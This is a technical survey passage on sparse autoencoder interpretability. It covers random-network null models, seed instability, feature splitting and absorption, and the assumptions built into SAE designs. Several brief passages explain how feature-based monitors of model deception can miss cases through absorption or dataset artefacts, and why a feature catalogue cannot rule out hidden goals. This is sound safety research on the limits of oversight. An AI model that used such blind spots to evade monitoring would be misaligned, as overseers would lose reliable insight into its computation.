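| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary compares trained SAEs with the best control for each test. The best controls scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, while trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. The paper concludes that the controls match trained SAEs.

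Saying that the controls match the trained SAEs overstates the results. Across both models, all three layers and two types of SAE, the team compared trained SAEs with controls 30 times on each test. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 comparisons for probing and 20 for editing. The remaining comparisons don't establish equality, because each SAE had only three training runs. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.81 in probing and its best control scored 0.74. The editing scores on that layer and on Llama are even less informative. Trained SAEs and controls all scored between 0.48 and 0.53 there, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at the intended change and leave everything else intact.

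### How much the controls can still learn

Each control has only one random part, and a score close to the trained version's counts against a test only if the test depends on that part. The interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. A soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder, so its score of 0.87 does not show that random activation patterns get good labels. The relevant control is the SAE with a frozen encoder, which did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

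Even a 30% pass rate is a problem when researchers choose which examples to show. If the sample is representative, about 22,000 of the 73,728 features in a dictionary with random encoder directions would pass. A researcher could fill many pages with the best of these features and make them look like discoveries.

The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees. If $r$ is the random starting direction, training can reach

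$$d = 0.8\, r + 0.6\, u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$, and training chooses it. Suppose some model variable has its own direction in the activations. A random decoder direction in Gemma's space will typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with it, but training can raise that to about 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary true direction has less than a 1 in $10^{315}$ chance of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points. This rules out an exact match, but a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the true one may be enough to edit a fact.

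They also tightened the limit, which is a good reply to this objection. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 shrinks the learned part of each direction from 0.6 to about 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Most of the editing score therefore remains when the decoder learns much less. With a decoder that could not learn at all, however, the editing score dropped to 0.55. So on layer 12 the editing test separates trained directions from random ones, and the control that matches the trained SAE has a partly learned decoder.

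The soft-frozen control's similar scores may also reflect a problem with SAEs more than with the tests. The published measurements stop after a tenth of the training, when the ordinary SAE's directions were still close to their starting points, so they don't show how far the directions eventually move. If the directions stay close, the ordinary SAE resembles the soft-frozen control, and similar scores are unsurprising. But most of each decoder direction would then be left over from the random start. Such a feature could detect a concept well, because its encoder has learned when the feature should be active, but its decoder direction would be a poor guide to the direction of any model variable.

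The paper describes its findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". This is the right reading, because the close scores make the tests weak evidence that a dictionary is meaningful but do not show that the trained features are meaningless. The paper recommends training all three controls alongside any new type of SAE and examining the gap in scores on each test separately.

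### Features from networks that have learned nothing

The other kind of null model leaves the SAE free to learn and randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
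- a version with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that a word never has the same embedding twice.

Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens. The team sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B label them and scored the labels by fuzzing. They expected only the noise version to score at chance.

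The paper plots the scores as curves but does not list the values. Across model sizes and layers, the random networks' curves lie much closer to the trained model's than to the noise version's. The reconstruction measures broadly show the same pattern. In the largest model, labels for the trained network's later layers scored worse than those for its earlier layers. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern in the two model sizes where the team tried it.

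One example is a feature from a fully random version of the largest model. It is active on the token "Stark" in all of its top texts, which mention the Starkville symphony orchestra, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. Its automatic label is "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

A random network can support this feature because it treats every "Stark" alike. The token starts with the same embedding each time, and fixed random layers turn similar inputs into similar outputs, so the activations for "Stark" stay close enough together for an SAE to find them. The noise version removes this regularity, and the good scores disappear with it. Heap and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why randomness need not destroy sparse structure. If the input is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the directions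 and $z$ their strengths, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The strengths are unchanged and only the directions differ. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments random networks sometimes made their input look sparser than it was. These experiments do not settle whether random language models mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

The detection claim and a weak encoding claim are both true of this feature and the token "Stark". Neither claim requires the language model to have learned anything, so a well-labelled feature is not by itself evidence that training gave the model a variable for the concept.

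Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does separate the networks. For each feature they computed how widely its activation spreads over different tokens,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top texts. A feature active only on "Stark" has $H = 0$, and a feature spread over many tokens has a high value. In the trained models the average rises from layer to layer, while in the random ones it tends to stay low. A high value alone proves little, because the noise version has high values throughout. But only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their labels well.

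They conclude only that the trained models' features are more complex and abstract, especially in later layers, and that average label scores often don't reflect this. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. The preprint's original title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, suggested a broader conclusion than the current title, which is about the metrics.

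### Replies, and tests that random features fail

The first replies to Heap's result came on social media. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports second-hand that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers consider the results valid but partly explained by the labelling procedure. This explanation is less of an objection than it may seem, because if the procedure gives high scores to features of a random network, its scores for a trained network need to be compared with those for a random one.

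In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He repeated the tests on the same SAE with different random seeds, compared scores with the ground truth on artificial data, and checked whether scores could distinguish stages of training. Two of the tests failed several of these checks, and he advises against using them. The others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed.

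Changing the comparison can make a weak test stricter. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, had a language model write passages from each feature's name and counted how many strongly activated that feature. This score did not separate SAE features from single neurons or random directions. The study then scored each feature on passages written for a different feature's name. Neurons and random directions responded to 36 to 66% of these passages, and SAE features responded to 2 to 4%. The random directions had done well on their own names because they were active on almost any text.

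A random network could produce a feature for a recurring token in the English name of the Golden Gate Bridge. But the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds to photographs and to other languages, which is much harder to get from random weights because nothing in an untrained network would map a Russian phrase and a picture to the same direction. Running the same sentences and pictures through a copy of the model with random weights would test this expectation.

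## Different features from the same activations

Null models test whether a feature depends on what the network learned. Even when it does, several dictionaries may fit the network's activations equally well. Suppose a model processes pictures that each show a circle or a square, in red or blue. It represents each picture as the sum of a colour vector ($r$ for red or $b$ for blue) and a shape vector ($c$ for circle or $s$ for square), so a red circle has the activation vector $r + c$. The four vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other.

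One possible dictionary has a feature for each of the four properties. Another has a feature for each of the four combinations, with directions such as $(r + c)/\sqrt{2}$, where the division keeps the length at one. Both rebuild every activation vector exactly:

$$r + c \;=\; 1 \cdot r + 1 \cdot c \;=\; \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{r + c}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

| For a picture of a red circle | Four properties | Four combinations |
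|---|---|---|
| Active features | "red", "circle" | "red circle" |
| Activations | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of activations (L1 cost) | 2 | 1.41 |

An encoder can produce the second set of activations. The formula $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt{2}\,(r + c) \cdot x - \sqrt{2})$ gives 1.41 for a red circle and 0 for the other three pictures. Since the errors are equal and the penalty is lower, training favours the combinations. (In practice the penalty also shrinks the activations a little. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the best achievable losses are about 0.14 for combinations and 0.20 for properties.)

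Even if the model's later layers read colour and shape separately and do not use the combination, the SAE would still learn "red circle". That feature would have perfect specificity and sensitivity. The detection and encoding claims would both be true, but "red circle" would not be a model variable.

### Two runs of the same training

An SAE's random starting values are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed and compared the results. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

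The same feature can have different numbers in different dictionaries, so comparing them requires a matching rule. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

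Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia activations with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the features without counterparts had excellent labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a test of how well it identified texts that activated the feature. The feature's assigned partner in the other run responded to characters embedded in longer words, often in foreign languages. Features that recurred in many runs had better scores on average, but a good score did not guarantee that a feature would recur.

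The amount of overlap depends heavily on the kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries, in SAEs trained for longer, and in SAEs that used the older activity penalty instead of TopK. This helps explain why other researchers, using penalty-trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, found a close match for 94% of features between dictionaries of equal size. Those researchers also used a looser matching rule, which compared only decoder directions and did not require one-to-one pairs, though Paulo and Belrose found that dropping the one-to-one requirement made little difference to their own count.

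Two SAEs can both reconstruct activations well and still learn different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Even those trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. Yet for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that two runs will converge on the same features with enough data, but their proof assumes that the training objective has only one best dictionary. The coloured shapes example meets this assumption, but its best dictionary is the wrong one.

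When a feature fails to recur in another training run, its information may be missing from that run's features or divided among them differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to investigate. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The unstable features were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their labels more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones.

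Together, though, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of the activation space as those from another. The runs seem to divide that region into different features, so a feature missing from one dictionary doesn't show that the dictionary has lost the information. Barez and colleagues note that broad groups of related features may recur more consistently than individual ones. They advise researchers to report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

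### Dictionaries of different sizes

The number of features chosen for an SAE changes what it finds. Three colours and three shapes give six properties and nine combinations, so a dictionary needs at least nine features, not six, to give each combination its own. This version of the example comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which defines canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks into smaller ones).

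Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding features to it from a larger one. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary lacked that information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information, which is now included twice. In GPT-2 small, 657 of the features in a 1,536-feature dictionary had no close match in a 768-feature dictionary. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On texts where that feature was active, the smaller SAE had a reconstruction error of 3.29, compared with 2.52 for the larger one.

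Other features in the larger dictionaries were finer versions of features in the smaller ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. In an early example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting that only adds detail is harmless, but Leask and colleagues also found features in large dictionaries that lay close to several features in a small one, as a feature for "blue square" might lie close to features for both "blue" and "square".

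They looked for such compositions by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, a "meta-SAE". It described each of 49,152 directions using about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke into parts whose labels included scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The Android feature broke into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the labels of the parts, it picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. (The originals had contributed to those labels, which makes the test easier than it sounds.)

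This is good evidence that "Einstein" isn't atomic in the geometry of the dictionary, but weaker evidence about GPT-2. The meta-SAE left about 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained. It is also an SAE, built like the first to use few active units, so it gives no more reason to think that GPT-2 computes with "Germany" than with "Einstein". Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify canonical units.

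### The model's own units or a useful description

Paulo and Belrose quote an early hope that the method could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might let researchers verify that a model will never lie. This requires the model to have one correct list of features. Philosophers of science would call this a realist reading, on which features are the units the model computes with and a dictionary can be right or wrong about them. On an instrumentalist reading, a dictionary is a description that serves some purpose, and a different dictionary may serve another purpose better.

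Paulo and Belrose take a view close to instrumentalism, calling a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

An instrumentalist can still say that a feature detects flattery, or that adding its direction makes a model's answers more flattering. But she can't count features to find out how many concepts the model has, or conclude that the model doesn't represent deception because a dictionary has no deception feature. Williams and colleagues see a job for philosophy in separating real empirical obstacles from artefacts of an explanatory scheme. Seed dependence is a real obstacle for someone who wants the model's own list of concepts, but much of it is an artefact of expecting a single list if she only wants a usable description.

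The most ambitious realist view is called the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the strong linear hypothesis with the idea that each direction has one meaning a person can understand in isolation. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. The name comes from a critic who worked on SAEs and accepted the weak linear hypothesis.

One argument against a single correct set of features is that it is unclear what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" could be one concept, "greyhound" could be another, or "dog" could be a compound of all the breeds. A dictionary can always divide concepts more finely, and in the limit it could have one feature for every text in its training data. It would then catalogue the data perfectly without explaining anything about it.

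Computer programs also use variables that correspond to nothing in their input or output, such as a loop counter, which records how many times a step has run. If a language model had such a variable, nobody would recognise it from the texts that activate it most, because its meaning comes from how the rest of the computation uses it.

The most fundamental objection is that a system can act on something it never represents separately. A chess program may choose a move because it searched two hundred moves ahead, but it may not store that reason anywhere. A bacterium behaves in ways that spread its genes, although no part of it represents that goal. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, a complete list of its features could still omit the goal.

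These arguments show only that this could happen, not how much of a real language model works this way. They don't cast doubt on the discovery of individual features, but they undermine the inference that a model contains nothing dangerous because a finished catalogue of its features lists nothing dangerous.

### Patterns in the data and variables in the model

An SAE is trained on the activations a model produces while processing a collection of texts, so a feature could reflect a pattern in those texts that the model has no variable for. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives the hypothetical example of a language model trained on texts that exclude Wikipedia. If researchers train an SAE on that model's activations for texts that include Wikipedia, the SAE may well learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation style, which was absent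 from the model's training data.

In the post's other example, an SAE trained on a model playing the board game Risk and the computer game Civilization might learn a feature that looks like "strategic deception". If the model actually uses a broader variable for power relations, and deception in those games happens to cluster in one direction, a monitor built on the feature would work in the games but miss deception elsewhere. The post therefore calls for evidence from the model's weights. Someone given five real features and five invented ones with similar properties should be able to pick out the real ones without looking at the dataset.

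A participant in another forum discussion made the point with an imagined model that draws animals. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty draw an animal from those numbers. An SAE trained on the later layers might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe", but those layers use only the fifty numbers to draw. Setting the numbers to the right values could produce a unicorn even if the model had never been trained on one.

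Steering would not reveal the mistake. The "giraffe" direction contains the right mixture of fur, size and tail, so adding it would make the drawing more like a giraffe, and removing it would spoil the drawing. To find the real variables, a researcher would have to change the tail without changing anything else.

Another participant replied that language models differ because they handle thousands of unrelated tasks, roughly one at a time, and a dictionary must cover all of them. Limited space therefore favours fifty reusable features, such as fur and tails, over a thousand features for separate animals. The participant conceded that an SAE could go wrong on a model with a single task. The argument is persuasive for small dictionaries but less so for large ones, which have more spare space. It also doesn't resolve the case of two colours and two shapes, where both dictionaries have four features.

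### Training for agreement

Seed dependence might be a fault of current training methods, in which case it is no reason to give up on a unique dictionary. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should make consistency between runs a standard goal, and they report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model. This score is the average cosine similarity over the best one-to-one pairing of features, so it can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of features above a threshold.

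Their theoretical argument rests on the spark condition: no two different sets of at most $k$ active features may produce the same vector. If the dictionaries meet this condition, reconstruct perfectly and have seen enough varied data, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. The coloured shapes show how much depends on $k$. With $k = 2$ the dictionary of combinations fails the condition, because

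$$(r + c) + (b + s) = (r + s) + (b + c).$$

A red circle plus a blue square gives the same vector as a red square plus a blue circle. With $k = 1$, however, the combinations meet every requirement, while the four properties (red, blue, circle and square) can't reconstruct any of the pictures. Two SAEs trained to the optimum with $k = 1$ would agree perfectly on the combinations.

The theorem also assumes an enormous amount of data. It guarantees a unique answer from a set of $k \binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, where $d$ is here the number of features. For 32,768 features and $k = 32$, that is more than $10^{200}$ examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. On small artificial datasets, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions much better than standard SAEs, with scores of 0.97 and 0.63. But in language models, Paulo and Belrose had found TopK SAEs less stable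 than standard ones.

Other methods build a preference for certain solutions into the training itself. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalised large weights in SAEs for a small Pythia model. The share of live features common to three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left most features dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 still live in one setting, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test an ordinary SAE of that size. Steering with the surviving features worked in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%, which is some evidence that the penalty improved the features as well as reducing their number. *Aligned Training* (2026) also reports more consistent features, in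 its case from tying each feature's encoder vector to its decoder direction.

In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained several SAEs in parallel and encouraged them to learn similar features. They had found that features learned by several SAEs were more likely to match the real features of the input, and their method helped recover those real features in artificial data. In a language model, agreement between SAEs trained this way can't be evidence that their features are real, because the training encouraged them to agree.

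Researchers can instead leave training unchanged and treat only recurring features as candidates for model variables. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from those that recurred most. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. This is a sensible way to make a shortlist, but it can miss rare concepts because unstable features tend to be the rarely active ones. A feature for one particular bridge, for example, could fail to recur simply because few texts mention that bridge. The further training also made some of the chosen features less typical of other runs, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

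### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg defended the realist view more precisely in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that a model builds every representation from a few atoms in a fixed set, and prove that under certain conditions no other dictionary is as economical. Another dictionary can't use fewer active features at a time, and if it has fewer features in total, it needs at least twice as many active ones.

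The theorem doesn't cover the coloured shapes, because one of its conditions is that activations are "rich", meaning that atoms occur together in many different proportions. In the example, red and circle always occur in equal amounts. If some pictures gave $1.5\,r + 0.5\,c$, the "red circle" feature couldn't rebuild them, either alone or with the other combinations. The example therefore depends on the equal amounts, and variation of this kind would count in favour of the properties. Whether a language model's activations are rich enough is unknown, and the theorem covers only exact reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve.

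A second result, the recovery principle, is that an approximate dictionary with too few features recovers the most common atoms first and adds rarer ones as it grows, provided the number of active features suits the data. Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from it and tested them on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features.

The first prediction is that many features in a small dictionary will also appear in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger sizes.

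SAEs trained on different text collections should also share the directions that are common in both collections. Pairs of such SAEs shared 26 to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was usually about 1% and never more than 15%.

The third and most surprising prediction is that a broad feature that splits as dictionaries grow should return once they are large enough to hold both it and its narrower versions. In a dictionary of 512 features, one was active on nearly all words beginning with "a". At 2,048, the closest feature was active on only 24% of words beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap". At 131,072, a feature for the whole group had returned and was active on over 90% of both. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed more active features, so some splitting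 may come from too strict a limit on the number of active features.

Peng and colleagues apply this to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whose neighbours in the dictionary include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco sites. They interpret these features as "molecules" that share an atom for the region. If they are right, the best-known SAE feature is a compound, and an SAE with a looser sparsity limit would separate the bridge from the city.

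Because the tests could have failed, they provide stronger evidence than another page of well-labelled features. But both models were embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of other language models as a next step. The first result also does not account for about 30% of the smaller dictionary. And we would expect atoms to persist across dictionary sizes, but we would expect the same of any strong regularity in the text.

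### Why agreement is not enough

If an SAE finds the model's own variables, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Two dictionaries with different variables can't both be the complete and correct list. A single failure to recur is weak evidence against a feature, but if a feature never recurs in dozens of runs, there is little reason to think it is one of the model's own variables, even if its label is good.

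Agreement between SAEs, on the other hand, can have causes outside the model. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had published. DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that all those SAEs had started from the same seed, so the matches probably resulted partly from the shared starting point.

Shared data can have the same effect. Every SAE trained on texts that include Wikipedia may find Wikipedia's citation style, regardless of how the model uses it. A feature such as "Stark" in a random network could also recur because the regularity is in the tokens. Training on different collections, as Peng and colleagues did, weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since most collections of text are about the same world. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) likewise distinguishes two explanations for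 features that different models share. They may be basic units that all models must arrive at, or they may be what similar tasks, data and architectures happen to produce.

A shared bias is harder to notice, because more runs only strengthen the agreement. Every SAE with a sparsity penalty favours "red circle" over "red" and "circle" when the activations allow both. A hundred seeds could all return the four combinations, and training on a hundred new collections of the same pictures would not change the result. Intervening on one property could change the conclusion. If replacing $r$ with $b$ in the activation for a red circle makes the later layers treat the picture as a blue circle, even when the model has never processed one, those layers use colour separately from shape.

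## What a missing or silent feature shows

A concept may have a feature in one dictionary and none in another trained on the same activations. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. The two larger ones have a group of features for earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing related in the matching region of the smallest. Someone who searched only the smallest dictionary might have wrongly concluded that the model has no concept of an earthquake.

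People can make a similar mistake when a feature exists but is inactive. Someone monitoring a "deception" feature may take an activation of zero to mean that deception plays no part in the model's computation. This inference is unsafe because of how SAEs are trained, even when the feature has an excellent label.

### Boroughs without features

Templeton and colleagues checked how completely their dictionaries covered some familiar categories. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. To find a feature for a concept, the team ran a phrase naming that concept through the model, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude label them. A person then judged whether any label singled out the concept. In the largest dictionary, the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

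The list refutes the claim that the model lacks information about those 13 boroughs, but it doesn't show how the model stores that information. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model has many more features than they found, and that larger SAEs might extract them. But the search would also miss a borough feature that ranked sixth or had a vague label, and the SAE covered only one point in the model. The model might also identify a borough by a combination of broader properties. In the paper's example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

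Whether a concept has a feature depends heavily on how often the training text mentions it. Chemical elements that are mentioned often almost always have features, while rare ones do not. In all three dictionaries, a concept was about as likely as not to have a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. Failing to find a feature is therefore weakest as evidence that the model lacks a concept when the concept is rare.

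### How a specific feature replaces a general one

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" with a direction $s$ and the word "short" with a direction $t$, where $s$ and $t$ are perpendicular unit vectors. When the model processes "short", both directions are present, so the activation vector is $s + t$. A dictionary with a separate feature for each direction needs both features to reconstruct this vector.

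An SAE can make the activations sparser by changing the decoder direction of the "short" feature to $s + t$ and keeping the "starts with S" feature inactive on the one word "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this absorption because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

| | Active on "sofa" | Active on "short" | Sum of activations on "short" |
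|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | "starts with S" | "starts with S" and "short" | 2 |
| After absorption | "starts with S" | "short" | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words exactly. (With decoder directions fixed at length one, the last sum is 1.41, as it was for the red circle.) Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. If $\delta$ is the share of $s$ that the "short" feature has taken over, $p$ is the probability of "short" and $q$ is the probability of any other word beginning with S, the expected penalty from these two features is

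$$p\,(2 - \delta) + q.$$

This is lowest at $\delta = 1$, when absorption is complete. The proof assumes that the specific concept never occurs without the general one.

The team confirmed this with artificial data built from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. When one direction occurred only together with another, the feature for the more general direction switched off whenever the specific one was present. The effect was weaker but still visible when the specific direction occurred alone 5% of the time. It also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no activity penalty.

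To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words followed by their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is always clear. In one SAE, a general feature for words beginning with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", although a linear probe on the same activations classified the word correctly. Another feature was active on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the general feature's, but it was about five times as active. It therefore contributed about as much to the "starts with S" direction as the general feature does when active.

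Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, while ablating any other feature had little effect. When the team removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature and repeated the ablation, it had no significant effect. The model had therefore been relying on first-letter information carried by the "short" feature, even though the first-letter feature was at zero on this word.

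Chanin and colleagues defined the absorption rate as the number of clear cases like this one divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They first set aside harmless splitting, such as separate features for "L" and "l". They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a replication on kubadvorak's personal blog, reports an average rate of 3.2% at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The rate was 12.7% for an SAE with about 22 features active at a time and 1.0% for one with about 445.

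Chanin and colleagues think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general feature is fully inactive and one other feature activates in its place. Less sparse SAEs show less absorption, but their first-letter features tended to be more sensitive and less specific. Nearly all the evidence comes from spelling, as kubadvorak points out, so the same rates may not hold for a concept such as deception.

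Even a low rate of absorption can matter, because the misses it causes are systematic. A feature that missed 3% of words at random would usually catch "short", but an absorbed feature can miss it every time. Suppose a "promise" feature works well on contracts and campaign speeches, but a "wedding vow" feature has absorbed the promise direction. A monitor that uses only the "promise" feature will miss the promises in wedding vows, however many it checks. Absorption could explain some of the low sensitivity found in features with good labels.

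### What each kind of SAE can pick out

Absorption affects nested concepts, but other concepts may never get a clean feature because of how they are laid out in the activations. A standard ReLU feature is active wherever $w \cdot x + b$ is above zero, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model places "cold", "lukewarm" and "hot" in that order along a line. A single ReLU feature can separate "cold" or "hot" from the other two, but any feature that is active on "lukewarm" must also be active on at least one of its neighbours. No single feature can therefore identify "lukewarm", even though the activations contain all the information needed to do so.

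*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE design has built-in assumptions of this kind. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. A TopK feature is active only when it is among the $k$ strongest, so its boundaries depend on the competing features and are more flexible. But TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of features.

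A test of the first assumption used artificial clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin from the other points, but not the clusters near it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 score of 1 on separable clusters but never exceeded 0.5 on inseparable ones. TopK features did somewhat poorly on both.

A second experiment used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK accounted for 80% of the variance in a cluster only when $k$ was larger than its number of dimensions. The other designs could use more features for clusters with more dimensions.

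Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE whose features respond to an input's distance from a learned point. It isolated both the separable and the inseparable cluster perfectly. It also did well on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and on a vision model, though they didn't test it on a large language model. They don't claim it is the best design for every purpose, since it assumes that concepts are separated by distance. But its success supports their main point that a concept missing from one kind of SAE may appear in another.

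### Days of the week on a circle

If the line of temperatures bends into an arc, a flat boundary can separate "lukewarm" from the other temperatures. But concepts that lie on curves raise a different difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that a model places the seven days of the week at equal steps around a circle of radius one. Four features pointing east, north, west and south can rebuild all seven days exactly.

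| Feature | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| North | 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| West | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The dictionary has lost no information about the days, but a search for a "day of the week" feature would fail because none of these features is active on every day. A search for a "Wednesday" feature would fail too, because both features that are active on Wednesday are also active on other days.

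A larger dictionary could have one feature for each day, with a bias that keeps it inactive on the other days. Tuesday would then need a single activation of 1 instead of two that add up to about 1.4, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary. A search for "Wednesday" would succeed, but no single feature would show that Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday, or that the week repeats.

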